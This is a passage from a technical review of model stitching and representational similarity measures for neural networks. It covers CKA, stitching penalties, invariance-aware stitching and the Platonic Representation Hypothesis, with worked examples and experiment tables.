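In a more deliberate test, they stitched a ResNet to itself with a layer that initially passed its input through unchanged. They then trained this layer to lower CKA while keeping accuracy high. CKA between the original and altered activations fell from 1 to below 0.7, while accuracy hardly changed. CKA is typically higher than this between a stitched sender's activations and those of a receiver with a different seed. The test shows how much distortion the later layers can tolerate when the stitching layer is trained to produce it, but not how much ordinary stitches produce.

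Another experiment helps explain why a closer geometric match doesn't always perform better. Csiszárik and colleagues limited the stitching layer to 4, 8 or 16 independent combinations of channels. Direct matching keeps the combinations that explain the most variation in the receiver's activations, while task-loss matching can keep those that matter for the answer. Task-loss matching preserved more accuracy, so the combinations that explained the most variation were not always the most useful.

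### The case for each measure

CKA takes little compute, requires no labels and gives the same score in both directions. It has no training step that could fail. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) attributes its popularity to Kornblith and colleagues' finding that CKA could detect the similarity between corresponding layers of networks trained from different seeds, while several common measures couldn't. CKA also responds to features that the present task doesn't need, which is an advantage for testing whether two networks have learned the same things.

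Bansal and colleagues prefer stitching for several reasons. It can discard irrelevant features, and it can show that one representation is better than another, which a symmetric score can't. The penalty is in meaningful units, while the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9 has no obvious practical meaning. The experimenter can also choose which differences to ignore. With a 1×1 convolution as the stitching layer, the penalty should rise if the same random shuffle moves the grid positions of every image's representation, because a convolutional receiver relies on the spatial layout. The same shuffle leaves CKA unchanged. A drawback of stitching is that the penalty depends on the task.

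That dependence matters for the Anna Karenina scenario, which is about representations as a whole. Bansal and colleagues conclude that SimCLR and supervised representations differ only superficially, in directions irrelevant to classification. That is fair for classifying CIFAR-10 images, but a feature irrelevant to those ten classes could matter for another task, such as locating the object. A low CKA isn't good evidence against the scenario either, since one stretched feature may be enough to cause it. Measuring how accurately a linear map can predict each network's activations from the other's would be more informative.

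### From similar activations to a small penalty

This prediction error also appears in a theorem from *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*. The theorem assumes a linear stitching layer, a squared loss and a receiver whose later layers are κ-Lipschitz, meaning that a change of a given size in their input changes their output by at most κ times as much. Let $f_1$ be the sender's representation and $f_2$ the receiver's, and let

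$$\tilde A=\min_{S}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|S f_1(x)-f_2(x)\|^2$$

be the error that remains after the best direct match. The argument has three steps.

1. Split the stitched network's error on an image into two parts: the difference between its output and the receiver's normal output, and the difference between the receiver's normal output and the label.
2. The Lipschitz condition limits the first part. Its average square is at most κ²Ã if the stitch is the best direct match.
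3. The second part is the receiver's own error. Its average square is the receiver's loss, R.

Combining the parts with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound

$$\text{stitched loss}\;\le\;R+\kappa^2\tilde A+2\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A R}\;=\;\big(\sqrt{R}+\kappa\sqrt{\tilde A}\big)^2$$

For example, if R = 0.04, Ã = 0.01 and κ = 1, the stitched loss is at most 0.09. If κ = 10, it is at most 1.44, which may be no better than guessing. Since κ describes the worst case over all the remaining layers, it can be very large when the cut is at an early layer.

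The paper describes this as a bound by kernel alignment, a family of measures that includes CKA, but à is not CKA. In the noise example, a sender with the 1,000 extra features can reproduce the receiver's ten features exactly, so à = 0 even though CKA is 0.10. In the cat-and-dog example with the small eleventh feature, CKA is almost 1 and à is only 0.01. If the labels are +1 and −1 and the receiver gets them right by multiplying that feature by 10, then R = 0 and κ = 10, and the bound is 1. The stitched network's loss is also 1, because the best it can do is always answer 0. So a high CKA alone doesn't guarantee a low penalty, and we also need to know how strongly the receiver amplifies small differences.

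*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* also notes that representations can be similar in the stitching sense without being aligned. This happens in the reverse of the noise example, where the receiver has the 1,000 noise features but its later layers ignore them. A sender without those features stitches perfectly, although à is 1,000. A milder case occurs in real networks, in the layers of ResNet-20 where direct matching failed but task-loss matching worked.

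The paper suggests that its results can help explain the stitching connectivity that Bansal and colleagues found, but the results explain at most part of it. The theorem shows that the penalty would be low if activations matched closely, but not why separate training runs should produce such activations. Bansal and colleagues measured neither κ nor Ã, and they reported classification errors instead of squared loss, so we can't calculate the bound for their networks.

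### From a linear match to the same units

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that a linear match between two networks can imply that they share individual features. Their result applies to networks built from plain layers with ReLU or a smooth version of it. If an affine map exactly converts one network's activations into the other's at two adjacent layers, and the task uses every unit in the earlier layer, then each of those units in the first network matches a unit in the second, up to a scale factor.

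With ReLU, a unit counts as used if some inputs push it across zero and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. Its output then bends at zero. An affine map can't remove or move a bend, so the two networks can match after the ReLU step only if their bends coincide. Yamins and Nayebi argue that hard tasks force a network of limited size to use many of its units, and prove approximate versions of the result.

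A low stitching penalty doesn't satisfy the theorem's main condition, because a stitch can succeed without reproducing the receiver's activations. The neurons that Csiszárik and colleagues examined typically didn't match one to one either. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since their direct matches were inexact and the networks may have had many more units than they needed. But it means we can't use the theorem to infer identical features from the 2021 results.

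### Stitching and usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, connect stitching to information theory. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two representations and $Y$ the label. The conditional mutual information $I(Z_2;Y\mid Z_1)$ measures how much $Z_2$ reduces uncertainty about the label once $Z_1$ is known. They call the representations functionally similar for the task if this quantity is zero and remains zero when $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are swapped, so that neither representation adds information about the label to the other. If the task were to reconstruct the whole image, the same condition would mean that the representations contain the same information about the image, which is how they define representational similarity.

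They first consider the case where the stitching layer can be arbitrarily complex and the receiver uses its own representation optimally. In this case, they claim, two representations are functionally similar exactly when each stitches perfectly into the other's network. Functionally similar representations can be stitched in both directions, but the proof of the converse has a gap because it treats equal amounts of information about the label as the same information.

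For a simple counterexample, suppose there are two equally common labels. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ each be a copy of the label that is wrong 10% of the time, with independent mistakes. Either copy can replace the other without increasing the average loss, so the stitching penalty is zero in both directions. But both copies together predict the label better than either one alone, because when they agree, they are right almost 99% of the time. The lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.33 with one copy and 0.18 with both.

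The second version of the theory uses the stitching layers that are actually available. It measures usable information, which is the reduction in loss that a given family of predictors can achieve. If the family contains only the receiver's later layers, with or without a stitch in front, the usable information that $Z_2$ adds to $Z_1$ is

$$\max\big(0,\;\text{stitched loss}-\text{receiver's loss}\big)$$

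This is the stitching penalty in cross-entropy, with negative values set to zero. If the receiver's loss is 0.20 and the stitched network's is 0.26, $Z_2$ adds 0.06. If the stitched loss is 0.15, $Z_2$ adds nothing, so the measure omits the improvement. The equation is exact, but it follows almost directly from the choice of predictors. None of these predictors can combine the two representations, so the independent copies in the counterexample count as functionally similar under this definition.

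The requirement for good stitches in both directions is still useful. Almudévar and Ortega turn it into a score by dividing the stitched network's accuracy by the receiver's and taking the lower result of the two directions. They used it for 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 trained vision models, always within the same broad type of architecture. Many pairs did about equally well in both directions, but a substantial number were strongly asymmetric. Some of this asymmetry probably comes from comparing layers at different depths, since a late layer may have discarded information that an early one still has.

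Their experiments also reproduce the pattern of disagreement from 2021 on a larger scale. When a linear map could predict each representation accurately from the other, stitching almost always preserved more than 95% of the accuracy, and it often did so even when the prediction was poor. CKA closely followed the accuracy of predictions that allowed only rotation and uniform scaling (R² = 0.94), though they tested this only on fully connected networks. All the models were trained with supervision, and none were transformers.

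Two representations that are functionally similar for a detailed task are also functionally similar for any coarser version of it, but the reverse need not hold. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 larger groups, scores for the groups were almost always at least as high as scores for the individual classes. A low penalty on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't guarantee a low penalty on finer distinctions between the same images.

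Of the 2021 pairs, the SimCLR and supervised networks meet the two-way requirement on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet stitches were run in only one direction. Direction matters less for networks that differ only in their seed, because either could equally have been the sender, so the reverse stitch should do as well on average. Stitching between networks of different widths was asymmetric.

Even the two-way results do not show whether the networks rely on the same information or on different information that is equally useful. One way to find out would be to train a classifier on both representations together and check whether its loss on new images is lower than with either one alone. Bansal and colleagues do not report such a test.

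## Successful stitches between networks that use different information

From 2022 on, several groups set up pairs of networks that compute different things and stitched them together. Many of the stitches worked, but they should have failed if a low stitching penalty is evidence that two networks compute much the same things.

### Joining late layers to early ones

Bansal and colleagues always joined layers at the same depth, but Hernandez and colleagues also joined layers at different depths. They used small residual networks with four stages of one or two blocks each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 designs, all more than 90% accurate on CIFAR-10. For each of the 256 ordered pairs of designs, they stitched every block of the sender to every block of the receiver. If the sender's grid was finer than the receiver's, the stitch shrank it with a wider convolution. If it was coarser, the stitch copied each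 position into a square of positions and then applied a 1×1 convolution.

They expected each sender layer to fit only receiver layers at about the same relative depth. Instead, accuracy was high whenever the sender's layer came proportionally at least as late as the receiver's. For layer i of a sender with I layers and layer j of a receiver with J layers, the condition is

$$\frac{j}{J}\le\frac{i}{I}$$

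When both networks have eight blocks, the sender's sixth block can therefore replace anywhere from the first one to the first six of the receiver's blocks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 showed the same pattern in both directions.

Hernandez and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the 2021 results, which covered only the case i = j. Their own stitches did equally well in that case. But if one sender layer can be stitched successfully into six places in the receiver, its success at the corresponding place is poor evidence that the two layers do the same job.

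They offer two explanations. The first is that the later layer still contains the information the receiver needs. The network may keep more detail of the image than people usually assume, or the stitch may not need that detail because it only has to pass on the class. The second, which they call the hacking hypothesis, is that the stitch finds activations that the receiver's own early layers would not produce but that still lead to the right answer.

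To test for hacking, they measured how far the activations produced by stitches trained on task loss were from the receiver's own, and did the same for stitches trained by direct matching. The task-loss stitches were usually further away, but the gap was smaller and less consistent than predicted, so they drew no conclusion.

### Layers that match other layers better than themselves

Balogh and Jelasity tested whether stitching can recognise a layer at all. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers from different seeds to classify CIFAR-10 images. For each layer, they found the layer in the same network that scored as most similar, which should be the layer itself. They then did the same between networks, where the best match should be the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often each measure picked the expected layer. We calculated the last row from the eight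 blocks of a ResNet-18 and the twelve of a transformer.

| Measure | ResNet-18, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet-18, different seeds | Transformer, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
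| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Random choice | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

With task-loss matching, only 51 of the 80 ResNet-18 layers were most similar to themselves. The other measures' perfect scores are nearly automatic, because the CKA of a representation with itself is always 1, and directly matching a layer to itself has an exact solution, which is to leave it unchanged. Task-loss matching started from that same solution, but training moved away from it.

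The comparison between seeds is fairer, and task-loss matching still does worst of the four measures. On the transformers it is barely better than random choice, though no measure does well there.

The 63.75% doesn't measure how much better the other layers did. Many stitches between distant layers came close to the receiver's full accuracy, so tiny differences in accuracy may have decided which layer ranked first. We think the test shows that stitching accuracy hardly distinguishes one layer from another, not that some distant layer is a much better match.

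### Activations outside the receiver's normal range

Balogh and Jelasity also found a more sensitive way to test the hacking hypothesis. For every layer where they inserted a stitch, they built a detector for unfamiliar activations:

1. Collect the activations that the receiver's own early layers produce for ordinary images, and train a separate, full-sized network to classify the images from these activations.
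2. Train this network further with activations from 300,000 unrelated images, so that it learns to separate familiar activations from unfamiliar ones.
3. Give it the stitched activations, and check whether it can tell them from the receiver's own.

The detector's verdict depends on a quantity called the energy. If $z_c$ is the detector's raw score for class c, then

$$E=-\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$$

The energy is low when at least one class gets a high score. Step 2 pushes it below −25 for familiar activations and above −7 for unfamiliar ones. The final result is the probability that a randomly chosen stitched activation has higher energy than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 means the detector can't distinguish them, and 1 means it separates them completely.

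With task-loss matching, most values were close to 1, even where the stitched network was highly accurate. The exceptions were early layers joined to themselves or to the corresponding layer of another network. Even stitches between corresponding layers produced unfamiliar activations towards the end of the ResNets and in the transformers. With direct matching, the activations looked normal whenever the stitched network was accurate.

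To test whether resizing the grids was the cause, Balogh and Jelasity built a ResNet whose grid never shrinks. Distant layers still stitched well, and the activations were still unfamiliar.

This is good evidence that accurate stitches often don't reproduce the receiver's representation. It is weaker evidence that the sender lacks that representation, because another stitch may reproduce it. Direct matching finds such a stitch at many layers of networks with different seeds. The result therefore counts mainly against using task-loss accuracy as a similarity score. Balogh and Jelasity still accept a failed task-loss stitch as evidence that two representations differ, but they recommend direct matching for claims that two representations are similar. In their tests on three image datasets, direct matching scores correlated strongly with differences in how well a linear classifier could use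 the representations, with average rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.98.

### Colour-based senders in a digit-based receiver

Direct matching doesn't help if the sender's representation has the form that the receiver normally gets but is based on a different cue. Smith and colleagues tested this with the digit and colour networks described earlier. The receiver was the digit network, which relies on shape.

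We have already seen colour-based senders outperform the receiver on its own at the first cut. The sender that had learned colours from images with random digits did so at all five cuts. Colour and digit always agreed in the images used to train the stitch, so if every 0 was on red, the stitch only had to map the sender's representation of red to one the receiver treats as a 0. When Smith and colleagues penalised the size of the stitch's weights in a similar experiment, accuracy stayed at 99.9% or above with the weakest penalty, even though it already dominated the training loss. Stronger penalties reduced accuracy, but they also prevented a network from being stitched to itself.

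A colour-based network might still pass on some information about the digit's shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a network trained on colour patches without digits into one trained on greyscale digits, and both trained and tested the stitch on the colour patches. Through the stitch, the receiver classified the colours with 100% accuracy at every cut, compared with 99.0% on its own greyscale digits.

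However, an untrained sender also reached 100% in this test. Untrained senders also beat the receiver's baseline in the earlier test, with colour and digit together. The colours are so easy to tell apart that a linear classifier could identify them perfectly from an untrained ResNet-18's activations at every depth. Bansal and colleagues had relied on untrained senders doing badly at late layers, so by their standard this task can't measure similarity.

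Smith and colleagues reply that Bansal and colleagues never made this control a condition for using stitching. They also think the success of untrained senders strengthens their case, because it shows another stitch that works without shared learned features. Both points are fair, but researchers still need to repeat the control on every new dataset. In a VGG19 test without the colour cue, an untrained sender did worse with later cuts, as in 2021.

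The two-way requirement of Almudévar and Ortega wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the digit network's early layers also work in the colour network. If colour and digit always agree, each determines the label completely, so the two representations are functionally similar for this task by their definition, but it's a mistake to infer that the networks have the same features.

### Why tight clusters are enough

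Smith and colleagues suggest that these stitches work mainly because the sender's activations form a separate cluster for each class. Linear algebra shows why such clusters can be enough for a stitch to work.

Suppose there are ten classes, and the sender's activations for each class lie close to a centre. Call the centres $c_1,\dots,c_{10}$, and suppose they are linearly independent, which means that none is a weighted sum of the others. Now choose any ten targets $t_1,\dots,t_{10}$, such as activations that the receiver classifies correctly with high confidence. Write the centres as the columns of a matrix C and the targets as the columns of a matrix T. Then the stitch

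$$S=T\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}$$

satisfies SC = T, so it sends every centre exactly to its target. An activation that misses its centre by e lands at $t_k+Se$, which is close to the target if e is small and S doesn't stretch it too much.

With two classes, we can do this by hand. Let the centres be (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the targets (5, −2) and (0, 3). The required stitch is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}5&-5\\-2&5\end{pmatrix}$$

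An activation of (1, 0.1), slightly off the first centre, goes to (4.5, −1.5), which is still near the first target. If we swap the two targets, another matrix maps the centres to their new targets equally well.

The calculation doesn't depend on what the clusters represent. They could represent colours or birds, or be generated at random, since random vectors with enough entries are almost always linearly independent. The argument also applies to direct matching, because the targets can be the receiver's own average activations for each class.

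To test the explanation, Smith and colleagues replaced the sender with artificial activations, which were random points scattered around one random centre per class. They fed these into a network trained on greyscale digits, just before its third residual block. When they increased the radius of the scatter from 0.5 to 1, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The receiver's own accuracy on digits was 98%, so increasing the radius changed the stitching penalty from negative to positive.

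But a 1×1 convolution is less flexible than S, because it must apply the same small matrix at every grid position and can't map each position to a separate target. The argument also requires the classes to already form reasonably tight clusters at the cut, which is most likely near the end of a classifier. So clustering explains late cuts well, and probably also why Hernandez and colleagues could feed late layers into early ones. It is less convincing for cuts in the middle of two CIFAR-10 networks, where the classes are usually harder to separate.

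### Noise, shifted labels and birdsong

Smith and colleagues present the stitches on digits with matching colours as following the 2021 setting, since the sender and receiver can both solve the task. Their appendix acknowledges one difference, that the receiver and the stitch were trained on different datasets, but the labels had the same meaning in both. This was no longer true with the colour patches without digits, and the mismatch is even more obvious in the remaining experiments.

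In the neatest experiment, they cut a network trained on greyscale digits, stitched it to itself and shifted all the labels by one, so that the right answer for a picture of a 7 was 8. The stitch learned to do this at late cuts, but less well at early ones. The network can tell a 7 from an 8, so it must represent them differently, yet the stitch turned one representation into the other. The two-class example swapped targets in the same way.

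The other tests used ResNet-50s. Two involved Stylized ImageNet, which Geirhos and colleagues made in 2019 by repainting ImageNet's photographs so that local texture no longer predicts the class. Networks trained on it have to rely more on shape. In each test, the stitch learned to classify the sender's kind of input. The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on the task it was trained for, except in the third row, where it is the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

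| Sender → receiver | Cut before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the classifier | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 96.59% | 100% | 100% | 76.13% |
| ImageNet, ten classes → birdsong | 25.00% | 75.60% | 88.40% | 77.98% |
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 61.53% | 70.43% | 74.34% | 60.18% |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 17.60% | 45.45% | 49.17% | 76.13% |

The noise consisted of 1,000 clusters, one for each ImageNet class. Accuracy was below 5% when the noise was stitched in before either of the first two blocks, nearly perfect before the third, and perfect after that. The result shows that the stitch and the later layers of an ImageNet network can sort 1,000 arbitrary clusters into 1,000 classes. It doesn't show that noise represents photographs better than the network's own representation does, because the baseline measures how well the network classifies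 real photographs, which is much harder than telling tight clusters apart.

The 88.4% accuracy in the birdsong experiment is less surprising than it sounds, because it mostly reflects how well the ImageNet network separates ten kinds of photograph. The cut came just before the classifier, where, as we have seen, a linear stitch can make up for almost any difference. The stitched network beat the receiver only at this cut. The receiver had learned to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and scored 77.98% on its own. One cut earlier, the stitched network scored 75.6%, which is more interesting, though slightly below the baseline.

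Only the stitch in the last row fails, and Smith and colleagues think its sender was too weak. By itself, the Stylized network classifies only 56.18% of stylized pictures correctly, so a stitched network could hardly reach the 76.13% baseline on them. If the baseline is instead the ImageNet network's 7.15% accuracy on stylized pictures, the same stitch succeeds at every cut. The failure therefore doesn't show that stitching can detect a difference between shape and texture.

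These experiments are not equally strong evidence against the 2021 work. The tests of distant layers are the closest to it, because they used the same kinds of networks, images and labels and changed only the choice of layers. The tests with colour-based senders are the next closest. The noise, birdsong and shifted-label tests show what a stitch can do when its task has little to do with what the receiver learned. They prove that success alone doesn't establish shared features, but they don't show that the original stitches between CIFAR-10 networks worked the same way.

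### Training the stitch on images the sender cannot tell apart

Instead of giving up on stitching, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter version. Ordinary stitching tests whether the receiver can use what the sender supplies. Their version also tests whether the two networks ignore the same things. It has three steps:

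1. For each training image x, start from random noise and adjust the pixels over 200 steps until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x. Call the result x′.
2. Give x′ to both the stitched network and the complete receiver, and train the stitch so that the two respond alike.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images, and measure how closely its predictions agree with the receiver's.

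The sender represents x and x′ almost identically, so the stitched network must give nearly the same answer for both. If the receiver also responds to them alike, changing the training images does no harm. But if the receiver responds to x′ as it would to noise or another class, the stitch learns that wrong answer and repeats it for x in the test.

For example, a sender might use only the colour of one pixel, with red meaning "cat". For a picture of a cat, x′ can then be random noise with a red pixel. A receiver that recognises cats by their appearance gives an unrelated answer to this noise, so the stitch never learns to connect the red pixel with cats.

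The stitch has to be trained to imitate the receiver. Training it on labels would not achieve this, because x′ keeps the label of x regardless of how the receiver responds to x′. Athanasiadis and colleagues tried three training targets: the receiver's final predictions, its activations at the cut (direct matching), and its activations at both the cut and several later layers.

Whether a stitch is trained on final predictions or to match activations directly affects which representations count as the same. In the earlier example, the sender has a single unit d = a₁ − a₂, and the receiver uses both a₁ and a₂. A picture with activations (3, 1) and another with (12, 10) both give d = 2. The receiver gives the same answer for both pictures, so a stitch trained on final predictions succeeds, but a direct match fails because no function can map d = 2 to both pairs.

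To score the result, they compare the full lists of class probabilities, g(x) from the receiver and h(x) from the stitched network:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{g(x)\cdot h(x)}{\max\big(g(x)\cdot g(x),\;h(x)\cdot h(x)\big)}$$

With two classes, g = (0.9, 0.1) and h = (0.8, 0.2) give an agreement of 0.74/0.82 ≈ 0.90. If h is (0.1, 0.9) instead, it falls to 0.18/0.82 ≈ 0.22. Unlike accuracy, agreement falls when two networks make the same number of mistakes but on different images.

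### Seeds, self-supervision and a pixel shortcut

Athanasiadis and colleagues used one CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 as the receiver and stitched four kinds of sender into it: the receiver itself, a network with a different seed, a SimCLR network, and a network trained on images with a coloured pixel that indicated the class. The last network did only slightly better than chance on images without the pixel, so it clearly depended on it.

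With ordinary stitching, all four kinds of sender agreed closely with the receiver at deep layers. This was true whether the stitch learned from labels, from the receiver's predictions or by direct matching, so direct matching, which Balogh and Jelasity recommend, doesn't solve the problem of stitches succeeding between networks that use different cues.

With the new training images, agreement for the shortcut network quickly fell to chance. It fell more slowly for the other senders, slowest for the receiver itself, faster for the different seed and faster still for SimCLR. The results are curves without listed values, so the order is clearer than the size of the gaps. This stricter test separates SimCLR from a change of seed, whereas in 2021 Bansal and colleagues had found penalties in the same range for the two on CIFAR-10.

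In another experiment, as with the colour-based digit stitches, neither network had learned the cue. The sender had trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on ordinary CIFAR-10, and only the images used to train the stitch contained a pixel pattern that revealed the class. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured the stitched network's reliance on these patterns by shuffling them among the classes and recording how much agreement dropped. Ordinary stitches relied on the patterns under every training objective. With the new method, reliance was much lower and often close to zero, although some remained in transformers when the stitch learned from the receiver's final predictions.

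The broad results also held for VGG-16, two sizes of vision transformer and a 100-class version of ImageNet. However, one check failed. A stitch from the larger transformer to itself, trained on that transformer's predictions, should have left the activations unchanged, but training didn't find that solution. So a low score in a large transformer can still come from poor training, as with ordinary stitching.

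### Networks trained to resist adversarial changes

An adversarial example is an image with a tiny change, often invisible to people, that makes a network give the wrong answer. Adversarial training includes such images so that the network learns to resist them, and the resulting networks are called robust. *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2023) notes that researchers generally consider robust networks' representations to be different from those of ordinary networks. For example, they can reconstruct an image from a robust network's activations but not from an ordinary network's.

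Even so, their stitches between robust and ordinary networks worked. Athanasiadis and colleagues describe the 2023 result as a finding that the two kinds are functionally similar. They repeated the comparison with two ordinary and two robust ResNet-18s. Half of the robust networks' training images were adversarial, with each pixel changed by up to 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

Every combination was again compatible under ordinary stitching on unaltered images. The stricter test showed clear differences between robust and ordinary networks. In that test, pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other pairs, including two ordinary networks with different seeds. The other architectures showed the same tendency.

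Athanasiadis and colleagues see this as support for an earlier claim that robust networks converge on a shared representation. That is plausible, but the method may favour robust networks. The images x′ start as noise and can look nothing like a photograph, so the test partly measures how networks react to very strange inputs. Ordinary networks may agree less because they react differently to such inputs, even if they use the same features on real photographs. This fits earlier studies cited in the paper, which found that ordinary networks have peculiar invariances of their own and that adversarial training reduces them.

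### What survives of the 2021 finding

None of this later work disputes the penalties that Bansal and colleagues measured. Independently trained networks can usually exchange their early layers through a small linear map, and Hernandez and colleagues found the same for many more pairs. The disagreement is about what this implies, which depends on how deep in the networks the cut is made.

The evidence that ResNets trained from different seeds have similar early layers is fairly good, but it no longer depends on the low penalty alone. Stitches between corresponding early layers produce activations within the receiver's normal range. CKA and the distance after direct matching also usually identify the corresponding layer, although neither is trained on the task. For late layers, low penalties are only weak evidence of similarity, because well-separated clusters are enough for a stitch to succeed.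 Whether the middle layers are similar is still unclear. Clustering is a weaker explanation there, but later sender layers can also be stitched successfully into the same places, so a successful stitch doesn't identify a particular shared representation.

The claim about training objectives has weakened more. SimCLR and supervised networks can still use each other's layers to classify images, but they no longer appear as similar as two supervised networks with different seeds. Ordinary stitching also can't distinguish a network that relies on a shortcut from one that doesn't, so the 2021 results don't show whether any of the stitched networks used the same cues.

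How much weight to give the stricter test is partly a matter of judgement. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no "oracle" for functional similarity, meaning no independently known right answer to check a measure against. They judged their method by whether it ranked pairs of networks as they expected. That expectation has a firm basis for the shortcut network, because they created the difference deliberately, but nobody knows in advance how similar the networks should be for SimCLR and a change of seed.

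## Whether successful networks converge: evidence from other methods

In the Anna Karenina scenario, successful networks learn roughly the same representations, but "the same" can mean several things. The table lists five versions of the claim, roughly from weakest to strongest, with the kind of evidence each one needs.

| Version | What the networks share | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Early features | Detectors for simple patterns, such as edges, in the first layers | Early layers of trained networks that match each other better than they match untrained ones |
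| Task information, up to a linear map | Whatever the task requires, in a form that a linear map can convert | Linear maps that work in both directions on new data, without relying on shortcuts or on class clusters alone |
| Geometry | Which inputs are close together and which are far apart | Similarity scores well above those of unrelated representations of the same size |
| Invariances | Which changes to an input leave the activations unchanged | Inputs that one network can't tell apart, tested on the other network |
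| Computation | The intermediate steps that lead to the answer | Changes to matching parts of both networks that have matching effects |

The versions overlap. Two networks with exactly the same geometry for every possible input would also share their invariances, because inputs at distance zero in one network would be at distance zero in the other. But researchers can only measure geometry on a sample of inputs, usually ordinary ones, and networks with the same geometry on photographs may differ on more unusual images.

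### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, extended the Anna Karenina scenario to networks that learn from different kinds of data, such as images and text. They claim that networks converge on one representation as they get larger and learn from more data and tasks, and that this representation is a statistical model of the world that produces the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. The hypothesis describes a trend, so it is compatible with large differences between today's networks.

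It is mainly a claim about geometry. To test it, Huh and colleagues compared nearest neighbours. Let $N^a_k(i)$ be the k inputs that network a represents most similarly to input i. Averaged over n inputs, the score is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N^a_k(i)\cap N^b_k(i)|}{k}$$

For a vision model and a language model, the inputs are images and their captions. If three of the ten images nearest to a photograph of a lighthouse have captions among the ten nearest to the photograph's own caption, that image-caption pair scores 0.3.

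Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of scenes. Models that did well on a range of other visual tasks had more similar representations than weak models did. They also compared vision models with language models on captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its representations agreed with those of the vision models. The highest agreement score was only 0.16, which means the models shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

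"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three causes of convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, leaving fewer that suit all the tasks. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is a single best one. Training also favours simple solutions, perhaps more strongly in larger networks.

They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world of discrete events. A contrastive learner such as SimCLR learns to distinguish observations that occur together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the inner product of its activations for observations a and b approaches their pointwise mutual information, apart from a constant:

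$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If two events each occur in 10% of time windows and occur together in 5%, they coincide five times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log 5 ≈ 1.61. If every image and every caption exactly identifies the event behind it, these probabilities are the same for both kinds of data. An image network and a text network should then learn the same inner products, and so the same geometry.

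Real captions leave out much of the image, and no image clearly expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from the paper. Huh and colleagues therefore expect representations of two kinds of data to converge only as far as the data share information. In their tests, representations of images and captions agreed more when the captions were more detailed.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations align across kinds of data but rejects the Platonic explanation. It objects that the probability distribution of events in the world isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The PMI argument is a partial answer, since it gives a concrete target for the activations, but only for contrastive learners in the idealised world.

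### Stitching as evidence for the hypothesis

Huh and colleagues cite several stitching results in support, including those of Lenc and Vedaldi and of Bansal and colleagues. They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who in 2022 joined a vision model to a language model through a single linear map and got good results in captioning images and answering questions about them. Also in 2022, Moschella and colleagues joined text models, such as an English encoder and a French decoder, without training a stitching layer. They described each input by its similarities to other inputs, which gave the two models a common format.

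The trained stitches support at most the claim that successful networks learn similar representations up to a linear map. Smith and colleagues argue that even these stitches don't establish that the networks share information, because their noise experiments showed that well-separated classes can be enough for a stitch to work. This objection is weaker against the results of Moschella and colleagues, who didn't train a stitching layer that could learn to match arbitrary clusters.

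Nearest-neighbour scores don't need a stitching layer either, but class clusters can raise them too. Suppose two networks group images into the same tight clusters, one per class, but arrange the images within each cluster at random. With 11 images per class and k = 10 neighbours, an image's neighbours in both networks are the rest of its class, so the overlap is 1. With 101 images per class the overlap falls to about 0.1, and with 1,001 to about 0.01. The networks do agree on the classes, but a small test set makes their agreement look much more detailed than it is.

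### Correcting for width and depth

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned, one of which is their width. When there are many activations and few inputs, some activations in one network correlate with some in the other by accident, and CKA adds up these accidental correlations. For two unrelated random representations with d independent activations each and n inputs, we calculate an expected CKA of roughly d/(n + d). In the paper's main experiment, d/n ranges from 0.19 to 8, which gives an expected CKA of 0.16 to 0.89. Activations in real networks are not independent, so the inflation is probably smaller in practice. The chance level of overlap between sets of k nearest neighbours is only k/(n − 1), whatever the width.

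Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so their highest score is more likely to be high by chance.

The correction works as follows:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and recompute the score, including the search for the best pair of layers.
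2. Repeat this many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
3. Rescale the real score s to max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ)).

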